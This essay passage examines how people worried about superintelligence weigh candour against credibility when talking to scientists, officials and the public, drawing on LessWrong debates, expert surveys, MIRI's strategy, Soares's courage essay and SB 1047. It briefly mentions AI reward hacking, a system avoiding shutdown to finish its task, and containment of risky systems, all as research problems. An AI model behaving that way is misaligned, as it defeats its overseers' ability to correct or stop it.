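The two sales techniques in Hurford's list also involve holding something back. The foot in the door relies on the pressure to stay consistent that Lumen Learning describes, and the door in the face relies on reciprocity. JoVE's *Persuasion Strategies* gives the example of a manager who turns down a worker's large request and then grants a smaller one because she feels she owes him a favour.

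One LessWrong reader objected that both techniques exploit biases, which rationalists are supposed to be trying to get rid of. The reader thought anyone who used them deserved to be sent away until they could be more honest. The site's members call such methods "dark arts".

In *great product lousy marketing*, a LessWrong writer asks why it should be wrong to use people's biases to persuade them of something true. The writer suspects that rationalists call this kind of persuasion bad because that is more comfortable than admitting they are bad at it.

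That may well be true of some of them, but both techniques work just as well for a bad request as for a good one. A person who gives in to them has learned nothing about whether the request was sensible, and the next persuader can use the same pressure to undo the result. This matters little if the aim is a single donation to a good charity, but more if the aim is to convince a legislator that AI could cause human extinction, since industry lobbyists will visit her too and she will need to know the reasons.

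Campaigners can also make both kinds of request honestly. A campaigner who really wants a tenth of your income, says so, and then settles for 1% is only bargaining. One who asks for a small gift and mentions that she will ask for more next year is hiding nothing, although her openness probably makes the technique less effective.

### People who cannot blend in

Following the weirdness points rule seems to mean both keeping quiet about open borders, which takes little effort, and hiding an accent or a disability, which takes a lot, if it is possible at all.

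In a comment on *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, Emery Cooper described losing the comfort of not needing to be liked. Cooper argued that most people already fear seeming weird and that the rule adds guilt to the fear. Cooper found the guilt hard to shake even without endorsing the reasoning behind it. People who didn't choose to be unusual may feel the most pressure to curate their image, and may also find it the most tiring. Cooper was unsure whether the community had been wise to spread the idea so widely.

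An autistic reader on LessWrong was open about being autistic, mainly because hiding it would have used willpower needed for other tasks. On this view, people have to budget their energy for hiding things because it can run out, just as credibility can.

In *Eukaryote Skips Town*, the pseudonymous blogger Eukaryote describes what the choice is like in a real career. Eukaryote moved to Washington, took a master's degree in biodefence and spent seven years hoping for a steady policy job, but never got one. At the going-away party, a friend suggested that Eukaryote had spent the weirdness points on being a little awkward and gender-nonconforming. Eukaryote was furious at the idea and wasn't sure the friend was right, but admitted that dressing more femininely would have been worth it for a guaranteed career protecting public health.

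Nobody could guarantee that conforming would lead to the job. Eukaryote pointed out that it would be humiliating to keep up the act for five years and still not get it, and that the effort would have left less energy for doing the work well. Eukaryote had kept quiet for years about some things, such as being bisexual and polyamorous, to seem unobjectionable to future employers. One career can't show whether conforming more would have helped, but this one does show that a person can know what she gives up by conforming and only guess at what she will gain.

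Another of Hurford's commenters thought that talk of limited points would cause fear and guilt, and proposed counting "familiarity points" instead. A speaker would earn these by finding common ground, for instance by discussing Christopher Nolan's films in some depth, and could then mention that *Interstellar* had led him to read about existential risk. This advice is kinder and still lets the speaker raise the strange idea, though it wouldn't have helped Eukaryote much in a job interview.

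### Everybody leaves things out

Defenders of the rule can reasonably answer much of this by saying that choosing a topic isn't lying. A doctor explaining a prescription doesn't add her opinions on the monarchy, and her patient wouldn't feel deceived to learn that she had some. Time and attention are limited, so every speaker has to choose what to discuss, whatever their principles.

An advocate can also delay sharing a view without hiding it for good. One forum commenter was only a little weird in public and became much weirder with people once they trusted him, because by then they couldn't easily dismiss him. Another recommended starting with what the listener cares about. For example, someone seeking political reform in a corrupt country could tell businesspeople that corruption slows growth and costs them money in bribes. If both claims are true, they are good reasons to support reform.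 But the commenter added that advocates needn't mention their own goals, which is riskier because the businesspeople may withdraw their support once reform stops being profitable.

Staying silent about a view therefore has almost no downside when nobody has asked about it and nothing else the speaker says depends on it. If she is warning about AI, her views on cryonics and open borders usually meet both conditions, but her reasons for the warning do not.

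### "Why do you study robustness?"

Suppose a researcher fears that superintelligence will cause human extinction. She hopes to make that less likely by working on robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps working in conditions its designers did not expect. After her seminar talk, a colleague asks why she chose the subject. She could answer in at least three ways.

| | Her answer | What he concludes | If he later learns her full view |
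| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | AI far more capable than people could kill everyone, and this work might help to prevent it. | She fears extinction. | He already knows it. |
| Partial | AI systems fail in situations nobody tested, and the failures will do more harm as the systems become more powerful. | She worries about serious accidents. | He learns that she is more worried than he thought. |
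| Misleading | She would just like self-driving cars to cope with fog, and she leaves the doomsday talk to other people. | She thinks the fear of extinction is silly. | He learns that she misled him. |

The misleading answer gives her colleague a false belief about what he asked, even though the word "just" might be the only false part of it. She may well want cars to cope with fog, and if she never mentions extinction at work, she does leave that talk to other people.

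In the talk itself, she could speak for an hour about robustness without mentioning extinction, and nobody could fairly complain, because she was choosing a topic. Once he asks for her reasons, "everyone chooses what to mention" is a much weaker defence.

The partial answer is true and gives one of her real reasons. It is a reasonable way to begin, especially with two minutes left and an audience that came to hear about her results. But it remains honest only if she is willing to say more when asked. She starts to mislead him if he asks how much harm she has in mind and she changes the subject. If she answers "possibly human extinction", he gets the full answer, having heard a sensible reason first.

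A doctoral student with no permanent job might lose a good deal by giving the full answer, which could also take over the rest of the discussion. But the full answer also invites the most useful criticism. Her colleague may know that her method works only on small image classifiers and is unlikely to carry over to systems that make plans. If he knows what she is afraid of, he can tell her this and perhaps save her several years, rather than recommending a better set of photographs because he thinks she is interested in fog.

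## How the budget was applied to superintelligence talk with scientists

The researcher who studies robustness because she fears extinction is a made-up example, but throughout the 2010s people who worried about superintelligence had to answer questions like her colleague's. They wanted help from machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, but many of those researchers considered superintelligence science fiction. Someone budgeting weirdness points could switch to a smaller problem or present superintelligence in a more conventional way.

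### What researchers found strange

Human extinction was probably the hardest topic to raise. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) reported that academics took him less seriously when he gave extinction as his reason for caring about AI safety. He was a doctoral student in Tübingen and had discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 people over several years, most of them also doctoral students.

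Saying the danger was close also used up credibility. When a reader suggested telling academics that they might not live to see 2040, and so could stop making twenty-year career plans, Hobbhahn replied that most people would think you were crazy.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving it, and therefore far surpass human abilities. In 2008–09, the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes the panel's finding of "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Broken promises had led to "AI winters" before, when funding and interest in the field collapsed. Researchers who remembered one had good reason to avoid sounding like the people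 who had made those promises.

Unfamiliar jargon made all this harder to follow. In a survey that Field published in 2025, 63% of AI experts still had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The figure was 77% for Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

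Academics were much happier to discuss robustness or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained system). They had published on both for years and had established methods for studying them. Hobbhahn found that starting with a problem like these made people more interested. They also pointed him to papers and methods he hadn't known about.

Some of the resistance had little to do with the ideas. A researcher who had started out in a large technology company's AI lab recalled that mentioning the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) was a faux pas even at lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting, took it as criticism of work they cared about, and associated it with LessWrong, whose politics they assumed they would dislike. Speakers could therefore lose credibility because of other people's opinions,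 however carefully they budgeted their own.

### The same idea in a drier form

Branwen's rule that strange content needs a conventional form offers a way to keep discussing superintelligence with scientists. In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, he points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about many of the same ideas, but nobody staged off-Broadway plays mocking Bostrom or wrote novels portraying him as a sinister billionaire's tool. He also thinks readers accept Yudkowsky's casual style on evolution or cognitive biases but are put off by it on obscure topics. His example is a post in which Yudkowsky called people bad parents if they didn't sign their children up for cryonics. Branwen suspects that a post by Yudkowsky on global warming, also controversial, would not have annoyed people in the same way.

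The comparison is suggestive, but the cases differ in too many ways. Bostrom had Oxford's prestige, as Branwen acknowledges. The cryonics post insulted its readers, which is a different fault from informality. Branwen's other example, the deep learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an even weaker test. Branwen thinks Schmidhuber did as much as anyone to lay the foundations of the field, but that his conduct made him its most disliked researcher. That supports Hanson's view that people punish odd manners more than odd ideas, but Schmidhuber's difficulties had little to do with how he wrote.

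Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a better case, because people who followed events at the time have argued about why it mattered. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI that year, recalled that an article by Stephen Hawking on the danger had almost no effect, while Elon Musk's blunt public remarks had a huge one. He took this as evidence that bluntness works. A reader objected that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a careful academic book from a university press, so the episode might equally show the value of respectability.

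Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important, but said that only its tone was conventional and that its scenarios were about as close to science fiction as they could be. Most later introductions were much more reluctant to discuss such scenarios. If he is right, the book followed Branwen's rule closely. Bostrom doesn't seem to have withheld the alarming parts of his argument. He made them easier to take seriously by hedging them and writing like a philosopher. So Branwen's rule is compatible with candour, unlike Hurford's tentative suggestion that effective altruists leave AI risk to MIRI.

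### The open letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter on AI research in 2015. It called for work on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and more than 8,000 people signed it. Almost anyone could support that aim, so a signature is little evidence of what the signatory thought of superintelligence.

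The list of research topics behind the letter, which Russell and colleagues wrote up as an article, is more specific. It begins with already respectable topics: unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then sets out four technical problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that the specification is what people want. Security means protecting the system from attackers, and control means being able to correct it once it is running. The second half, on long-term research, applies the same four headings to machines that surpass humans at most mental tasks.

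| Heading | In systems of the time | In far more capable systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Proving that a driverless car's software meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe after modifying itself many times |
| Validity | A robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again | A system takes control of its own reward signal |
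| Security | Outsiders break into an AI system | A system that may cause harm has to be kept in a "container" |
| Control | A driverless car hands over to its human driver | A system avoids being switched off because it could not then finish its task |

A reader who accepts the middle column is already partway to accepting the right-hand one. This is a gentle introduction, but Russell and colleagues still discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion by name, and they recommend extending or criticising MIRI's work.

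They also expected readers to find the long-term half absurd, so they pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that the chance of building such machines need only be large enough to matter, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The starkest phrase in the article, that powerful systems "would threaten humanity", is quoted from a Stanford study, so the most alarming claim had the university's prestige behind it.

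All of this fits the weirdness-points rule, but nothing in the article shows that the rule guided it. Russell and colleagues drafted it with help from people who had attended a broad conference on the future of AI. Such a group would probably have covered jobs and driverless cars even if nobody had worried about looking strange. Their care also didn't protect them completely, and they complain in the conclusion that people had called their research agenda "anti-AI".

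### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is the clearest example of choosing a smaller subject. It covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were then at Google Brain and later co-founded Anthropic. Their four co-authors were at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

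Amodei and colleagues' main example is a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designers can't check every decision it makes about what to throw away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It has to experiment without doing anything dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that are harmless in an office might also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). For each problem, Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments that researchers could run immediately.

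"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains in its introduction why it leaves out superintelligence. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal. The paper argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

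This is an argument about how to do good research, with no mention of credibility. Someone budgeting weirdness points avoids a subject because raising it would make listeners trust her less, while someone who prefers tractable problems would avoid it even if no one were listening. Both motives can lead to the same paper, so the choice of topic isn't evidence of either.

Bensinger suspected the first motive. In 2022, he ranked introductions to AI risk by how hard their writers had tried to sound normal, and put *Concrete Problems* first. He was judging from the text, which gives several reasons to doubt that the team was hiding anything. *Concrete Problems* describes the "futurist community" that worried about superintelligence, names MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and mentions that two of the team had written informally about AI safety elsewhere. It also acknowledges a Future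 of Life Institute grant for one member of the team. The team expected its empirical approach to help with both short-term and long-term risks, which is a good reason to take it even for someone worried mainly about the long term.

A suspicious reader could reply that the paper described AI's expected effects as "overwhelmingly beneficial" and said only that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge. Settling the matter would take private letters or frank recollections. By the standard of the robustness researcher's three answers, the paper is partial rather than misleading, because it mentions the larger worry and points readers to work on it.

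Hobbhahn, by contrast, explicitly advises people not to be alarmist or start with extinction because academics will take them less seriously. He also recommends *Concrete Problems* as one of the most useful things to send them. He observed that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even without peer review, which gives some support to Branwen's rule.

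### Why worried researchers said little

Bensinger argued against this caution in "The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML", a June 2022 LessWrong post. He argued that worry about AGI was spreading far too slowly, mainly because researchers who became worried usually didn't tell their colleagues. He considered this a bigger obstacle than informed disagreement or a shortage of written arguments.

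He gave several reasons for scientists' silence. AGI sounds weird, and nobody wants to seem like a weird outsider. Colleagues may hear a warning as an attack on the field's status. Scientists are also unused to forecasting technology or to holding back research because of its long-term effects, so anyone who does either feels alone.

This could keep a whole group quiet. Suppose eight of the twelve people in a research group privately take the danger seriously, but each will say so only after hearing two others do it. Nobody speaks, and each of the eight concludes that she is nearly alone. Each is budgeting sensibly given what she can observe, but their silence makes the subject look stranger than it is. If any two spoke up anyway, the other six would follow, but those two would be risking their credibility for everyone else's benefit, much like the first person to adopt a rare trait in Grace's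 account.

Bensinger also thought machine learning researchers were torn between wanting AI to sound powerful, so that their work would seem important, and wanting to sound sober. In his view, nobody can talk accurately and in detail about the future of AI without sounding like a "sci-fi weirdo", so researchers looked for ways to avoid the subject. They argued about whether "AGI" was the right word, or promised that AI would cure cancer without explaining how. Some said only that the large effects would come someday, and others said that thinking about the future wasn't a scientist's job.

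Bensinger urged people to say what they actually thought. "We need to throw a brick through the Overton window," he wrote. This is nearly the opposite of Hurford's advice, though both wanted people to take the same danger seriously. Hurford assumed that an idea's strangeness is fixed, at least for the moment, while Bensinger argued that an idea stays strange partly because the people who believe it keep quiet.

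His readers offered less flattering explanations for the silence. One had read most of the introductions Bensinger recommended and found many of them old, long or badly organised, with too many unexamined assumptions. Another worked in high-frequency trading, where software already acts with considerable autonomy under tight constraints. He didn't find the arguments very strong, and suspected that effective altruists accepted them because the people who join are the ones who are convinced. The former lab researcher thought better arguments would achieve little because most scientists take their moral cues from what their colleagues reward.

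These explanations matter because fear of looking odd can only silence people who are already worried. A researcher who has heard the argument and found it weak isn't staying quiet to save weirdness points. Finding out how many researchers were in each group required asking them in private.

### Asking them directly

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who works on drawing researchers into AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates had picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The interviews covered subjects that use up weirdness points. Gates asked when AGI would arrive, and presented the claims that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

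Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, and 22% said it never would. They were split on whether the arguments about danger were valid. Common objections were that developers would test systems before releasing them, or would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Many of these researchers did disagree when asked, which counts against the strongest version of Bensinger's claim. But the results also partly support him, because many were hearing the argument for the first time. While 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

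Five or six months later, 51% of the participants who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation about a topic that supposedly ruins a speaker's credibility. They are self-reported and there was no comparison group, so they may overstate the interviews' effect. Still, 95% of participants replied when Gates's team contacted them again, which is unlikely if they had dismissed Gates as a crank. A long private conversation may succeed where the short passages in Field's survey failed, because a speaker has time to raise ideas that would sound absurd in a paragraph.

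Later that year, Gates and Collin Burns asked a much smaller group of conference authors to rate eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks, on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports a sample of 28 people for most items and 29 or 30 for some. Participants preferred material that machine learning researchers had written for one another. They rated "More Is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, highest. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, though effective altruists tended to like the talk. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

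This is weaker support for budgeting than it looks. One reader noticed that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until the last of the four posts that participants read. An article that avoided the subject might have scored higher still without persuading anyone. Another reader thought that the two least popular items were probably also the most direct about existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions would lead people to work on less relevant problems. The items also differed in length, author and style, so 28 people's ratings can't show which of these mattered.

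Hobbhahn's report has no ratings or follow-up, but it covers many more conversations. He gave talks and presented a poster at two events for European doctoral students, with about 150 and 200 participants. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. The few professors and postdocs he talked to were the most dismissive. He guessed that their status depended on their current research, and that they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come and go.

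He compared their reaction to his own scepticism when people claim that fertiliser or nuclear power stations will wipe out humanity, which he doubts because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. On this account, the listener is reacting more to a missing argument than to the strangeness of the conclusion. The remedy is to give the argument first, which takes time but doesn't require hiding the conclusion.

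When a commenter objected that avoiding the topic of extinction would leave people confused about what AI safety is, Hobbhahn answered that he had advised only against starting with it. Many of his conversations reached it after about half an hour. Another reader pointed out that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. In his post, though, he also wrote that he found it easier not to talk about extinction unless people asked, which is not fully consistent with his reply.

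Hobbhahn's experience supported the commenter's worry. He kept meeting academics who thought AI safety was about fairness, driverless cars or medical software. Others wanted to describe their existing research as safety work without changing it much, which he admitted he had done himself. The less strange a speaker makes the subject sound, the easier it is for a listener to agree without understanding it. Even academics who accepted that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, mostly because they needed to publish and knew that safety research could hurt an academic career. They also had their own credibility to protect. Hobbhahn had the most success when he could suggest a safety topic close to their existing work.

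### What experts say now

Before reading their passages, 77% of the experts in Field's 2025 survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

Since 77% of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that people overstate the risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Such a person will probably be receptive to a talk on making AI reliable and dismissive of one on extinction. About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most of the people Field emailed never replied, so opinion among AI experts as a whole may be somewhat different.

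Experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That would favour explaining the ideas over avoiding them, but being worried could also lead people to read about the subject. Some participants disliked what they read for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

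The usual reference for the danger itself is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. One version of a question, answered by 1,321 people, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of the four differently worded questions and 10% for the other.

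AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that had convened the sceptical panel. He declined after reading the questions, and told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate the field's concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly suspected that a few powerful voices were filling public debate with extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and found that views differed across the field.

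The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on forecasts AI experts made in May and June 2026. The institute asked them for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI.

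The table compares these answers with those of two groups that had sought out the subject. One is 59 people at a 2026 summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The other is the audience at the Harvard book talk, who answered before the talk began. The question they were asked also specified that AI development would be unimpeded.

| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
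| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The rows measure different outcomes, so they are only roughly comparable. But the typical researcher in these surveys would not rule out the claim that AI research might end in human extinction, though the claim that it probably will is still far from the typical view. In the 2010s, a speaker lost credibility with AI researchers by raising the subject at all. Now her credibility may depend more on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is and how soon she expects it.

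People can't always say at work what they would write in an anonymous survey, though. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, which had met with general scepticism on the 2008–09 panel.

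How freely researchers could talk about self-improving AI depended on where they worked. Those at leading AI companies all reported regular internal discussions of it, and one said that the company's leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that a person who brings it up in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at one of the companies had the impression that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

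Hollander's idea of a separate balance in each group predicts this kind of difference, so the advice to start with robustness is still useful to a doctoral student but largely out of date for an employee of an AI company. But an academic may mistake an employee's sincere warning for advertising. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

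## The dispute over candour in AI risk advocacy since 2024

In 2024, MIRI shifted its main effort from technical research to persuading governments and the public. Its communications strategy for that year aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Until they agree, MIRI wants governments and companies to install an "off-switch", its name for international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous projects later.

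MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, had been in the job for a year and had often been advised to be less blunt. Several people told MIRI to stay well inside the Overton window, to "hoard status and credibility points", and to spend none on being weird. This goes further than Hurford's rule, which tells people to save points for the view that matters most. For MIRI, that view is the danger of superintelligence, so the advice meant not spending points even on that.

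MIRI gave three reasons for refusing:

- Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach. MIRI believes that many of their staff agree with it in private and water the message down in public, which leaves a gap for someone candid.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
- Pragmatic speech won't get the job done. The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that governments will take them only if they understand what MIRI thinks will happen otherwise.

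The argument about a gap supports one organisation being blunt while others are careful. That is close to Hurford's old suggestion of leaving AI risk to MIRI, and the argument would no longer apply if everybody followed MIRI's example. The argument about drastic measures is stronger, but it depends on how much an advocate wants. Someone who wants companies to file safety reports can probably get that without mentioning extinction, but it is hard to imagine a worldwide shutdown happening without anyone explaining why it was needed.

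MIRI expects that its bluntness may lead people to discount it or stop inviting it for a while, and hopes to keep a reputation for straight talk. One reader praised the strategy's honesty but rejected its premise. This reader put the chance of doom below 20%, thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%, and complained that MIRI rarely makes predictions anyone could check before the catastrophe. MIRI's candour drew a clear objection, which is useful, but it couldn't make up for an argument the reader found weak.

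### Soares's case for courage

In June 2025, Nate Soares extended the argument to everyone who works on AI policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he claims that far too many people who fear superintelligence talk to officials about milder dangers instead, and he calls this cowardly.

Part of his case is that people are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems embarrassed to think AI could kill everyone teaches the listener that the belief is embarrassing. A speaker who treats it as an obvious, serious threat, and mentions that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the worry, is more likely to be taken seriously. If he is right, how much credibility an advocate loses by voicing a view depends partly on how she voices it. An advocate who apologises for her view because she expects a bad reception may help cause one, and then take it as proof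 that she should have kept quiet.

He also thinks listeners notice when a request doesn't match the danger. Someone who believes that everyone will die and asks only for an annual report looks "fishy", and the listener starts wondering what the speaker is really after.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. The guests had been protecting their credibility by hiding a view the official already held. Soares chose this anecdote, however, so it is weak evidence of how common such officials are.

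He uses "courage" to mean saying what one thinks the main problem is, which he regards as compatible with good manners. He gave examples in the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Telling someone that AI is their most likely cause of death meets his standard if the speaker believes it. Saying that "we can all agree" it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons does not meet it if the speaker is mainly worried about superintelligence, though it would be candid from someone mainly worried about terrorists.

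Candid people won't all say the same thing. A commenter who disagreed with Soares about a great deal, including the title of his book, agreed that anyone who raises a concern should do so without shame. The commenter thought that there is a real way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. Another participant, writing from the perspective of a 25% risk, could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things much worse. The participant compared calling for a halt in this way to Iranian leftists confidently calling for the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

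### Who praised the book

Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which was due out that autumn. They had asked a range of people to read and endorse it in advance. Soares was fairly open about how selective the results were.

| Group | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
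| People with a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all thought the issue important, and most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many didn't do endorsements but offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |

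The result for national security professionals is the most informative because Soares says how many people he approached. Five out of seven is a high rate for a book with that title, in a profession he had expected to be much less receptive. He and Yudkowsky tried to record their attempts with people with a slight connection, but the record "quickly devolved into chaos", so he may have forgotten some failures.

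A LessWrong moderator who selected the essay for wider attention found this evidence "only moderately convincing", since a lot of effort had probably gone into getting strong quotations. Someone from the book's team replied in the discussion that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the team had picked only the best ones, because it is usually impossible to find any that good. That is a reasonable argument against the claim that no serious person would endorse such a book, but it doesn't help much to show whether blunt speech works better than careful speech. To test that, Soares would have needed to show a gentler book to another seven professionals and compare their responses.

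Elected officials, the group MIRI most wants to persuade, give the least support to Soares's case. Some praised the book in private, but no member of Congress had yet endorsed it publicly. They seem to have been protecting their own credibility, and Soares's courage had not made it safe for them to speak openly.

### Plain without being presumptuous

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most detailed reply in the thread. He agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of what they say, but thought Soares was wrong to recommend treating the danger as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. He argued that a listener who hears a contentious claim presented as obvious may wonder whether the speaker takes her for an idiot, or whether he is an ideologue who doesn't know how many people disagree. It also becomes harder for her to ask why anyone would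 believe the claim.

Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly and marking which parts are harder to accept. When he talks about AI, he tries to show that he considers "AI is a huge deal" easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He admitted that a blogger had once criticised him for making the mistake he was describing in a talk where he had hoped for objections but had not made that clear.

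Soares accepted most of this. He said he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious, and that he had been thinking of people who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and forget to mention that they consider the whole situation reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much. He suspected that people sound uncertain in front of officials because they fear their position is unpalatable, which is the usual weirdness-points explanation.

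They also disagreed about what the dinner showed. Shlegeris took it as evidence about which beliefs officials receive well, not about how boldly to express them. An official who already fears superintelligence will presumably respond well to someone who mentions it, even nervously.

Commenters in the thread also disagreed about how far candour should go. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who believe AI companies are endangering every child on Earth must be willing to call the companies' staff evil, or nobody will believe them. Others objected that this would drive away people who might change their minds. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had pre-ordered the book, wrote after someone brought up Adolf Eichmann that such comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares ruled that arguing over whether to call a perceived evil "evil" was on topic,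 but discouraged arguing over whether AI company staff are evil. Advocates can lose credibility with one audience by warning about a technology and with another by condemning the people building it, so those who hold both views still have to decide when to voice each.

### The defeat of SB 1047

The disagreement was sharpest over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on anonymous supporters, describes the bill as forcing companies to take steps against existential catastrophes. Soares describes it as more or less requiring annual safety reports, and says the text barely alluded to extinction.

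He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules to prevent it. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill told him he had been wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put America behind China, and that J. D. Vance had said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, rather than as a response to a threat of extinction.

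He conceded that the veto couldn't settle the matter, because each of them could explain it. Bayes' rule shows why. Anyone comparing the two theories should update as follows:

odds after the veto = odds before × P(veto | Soares is right) ÷ P(veto | his friend is right).

If both theories gave the bill as written a 60% chance of failing, the veto is no reason to favour either. A blunter bill would have been a better test, but Shlegeris thought it would have failed too. It would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see which opponents it would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the original surely wouldn't have switched sides.

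Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version of the bill was less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have coloured this memory. He thought people had learned from the actual bill that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that companies could deal with the problem by filing reports. Shlegeris replied that the bill would have somewhat reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law.

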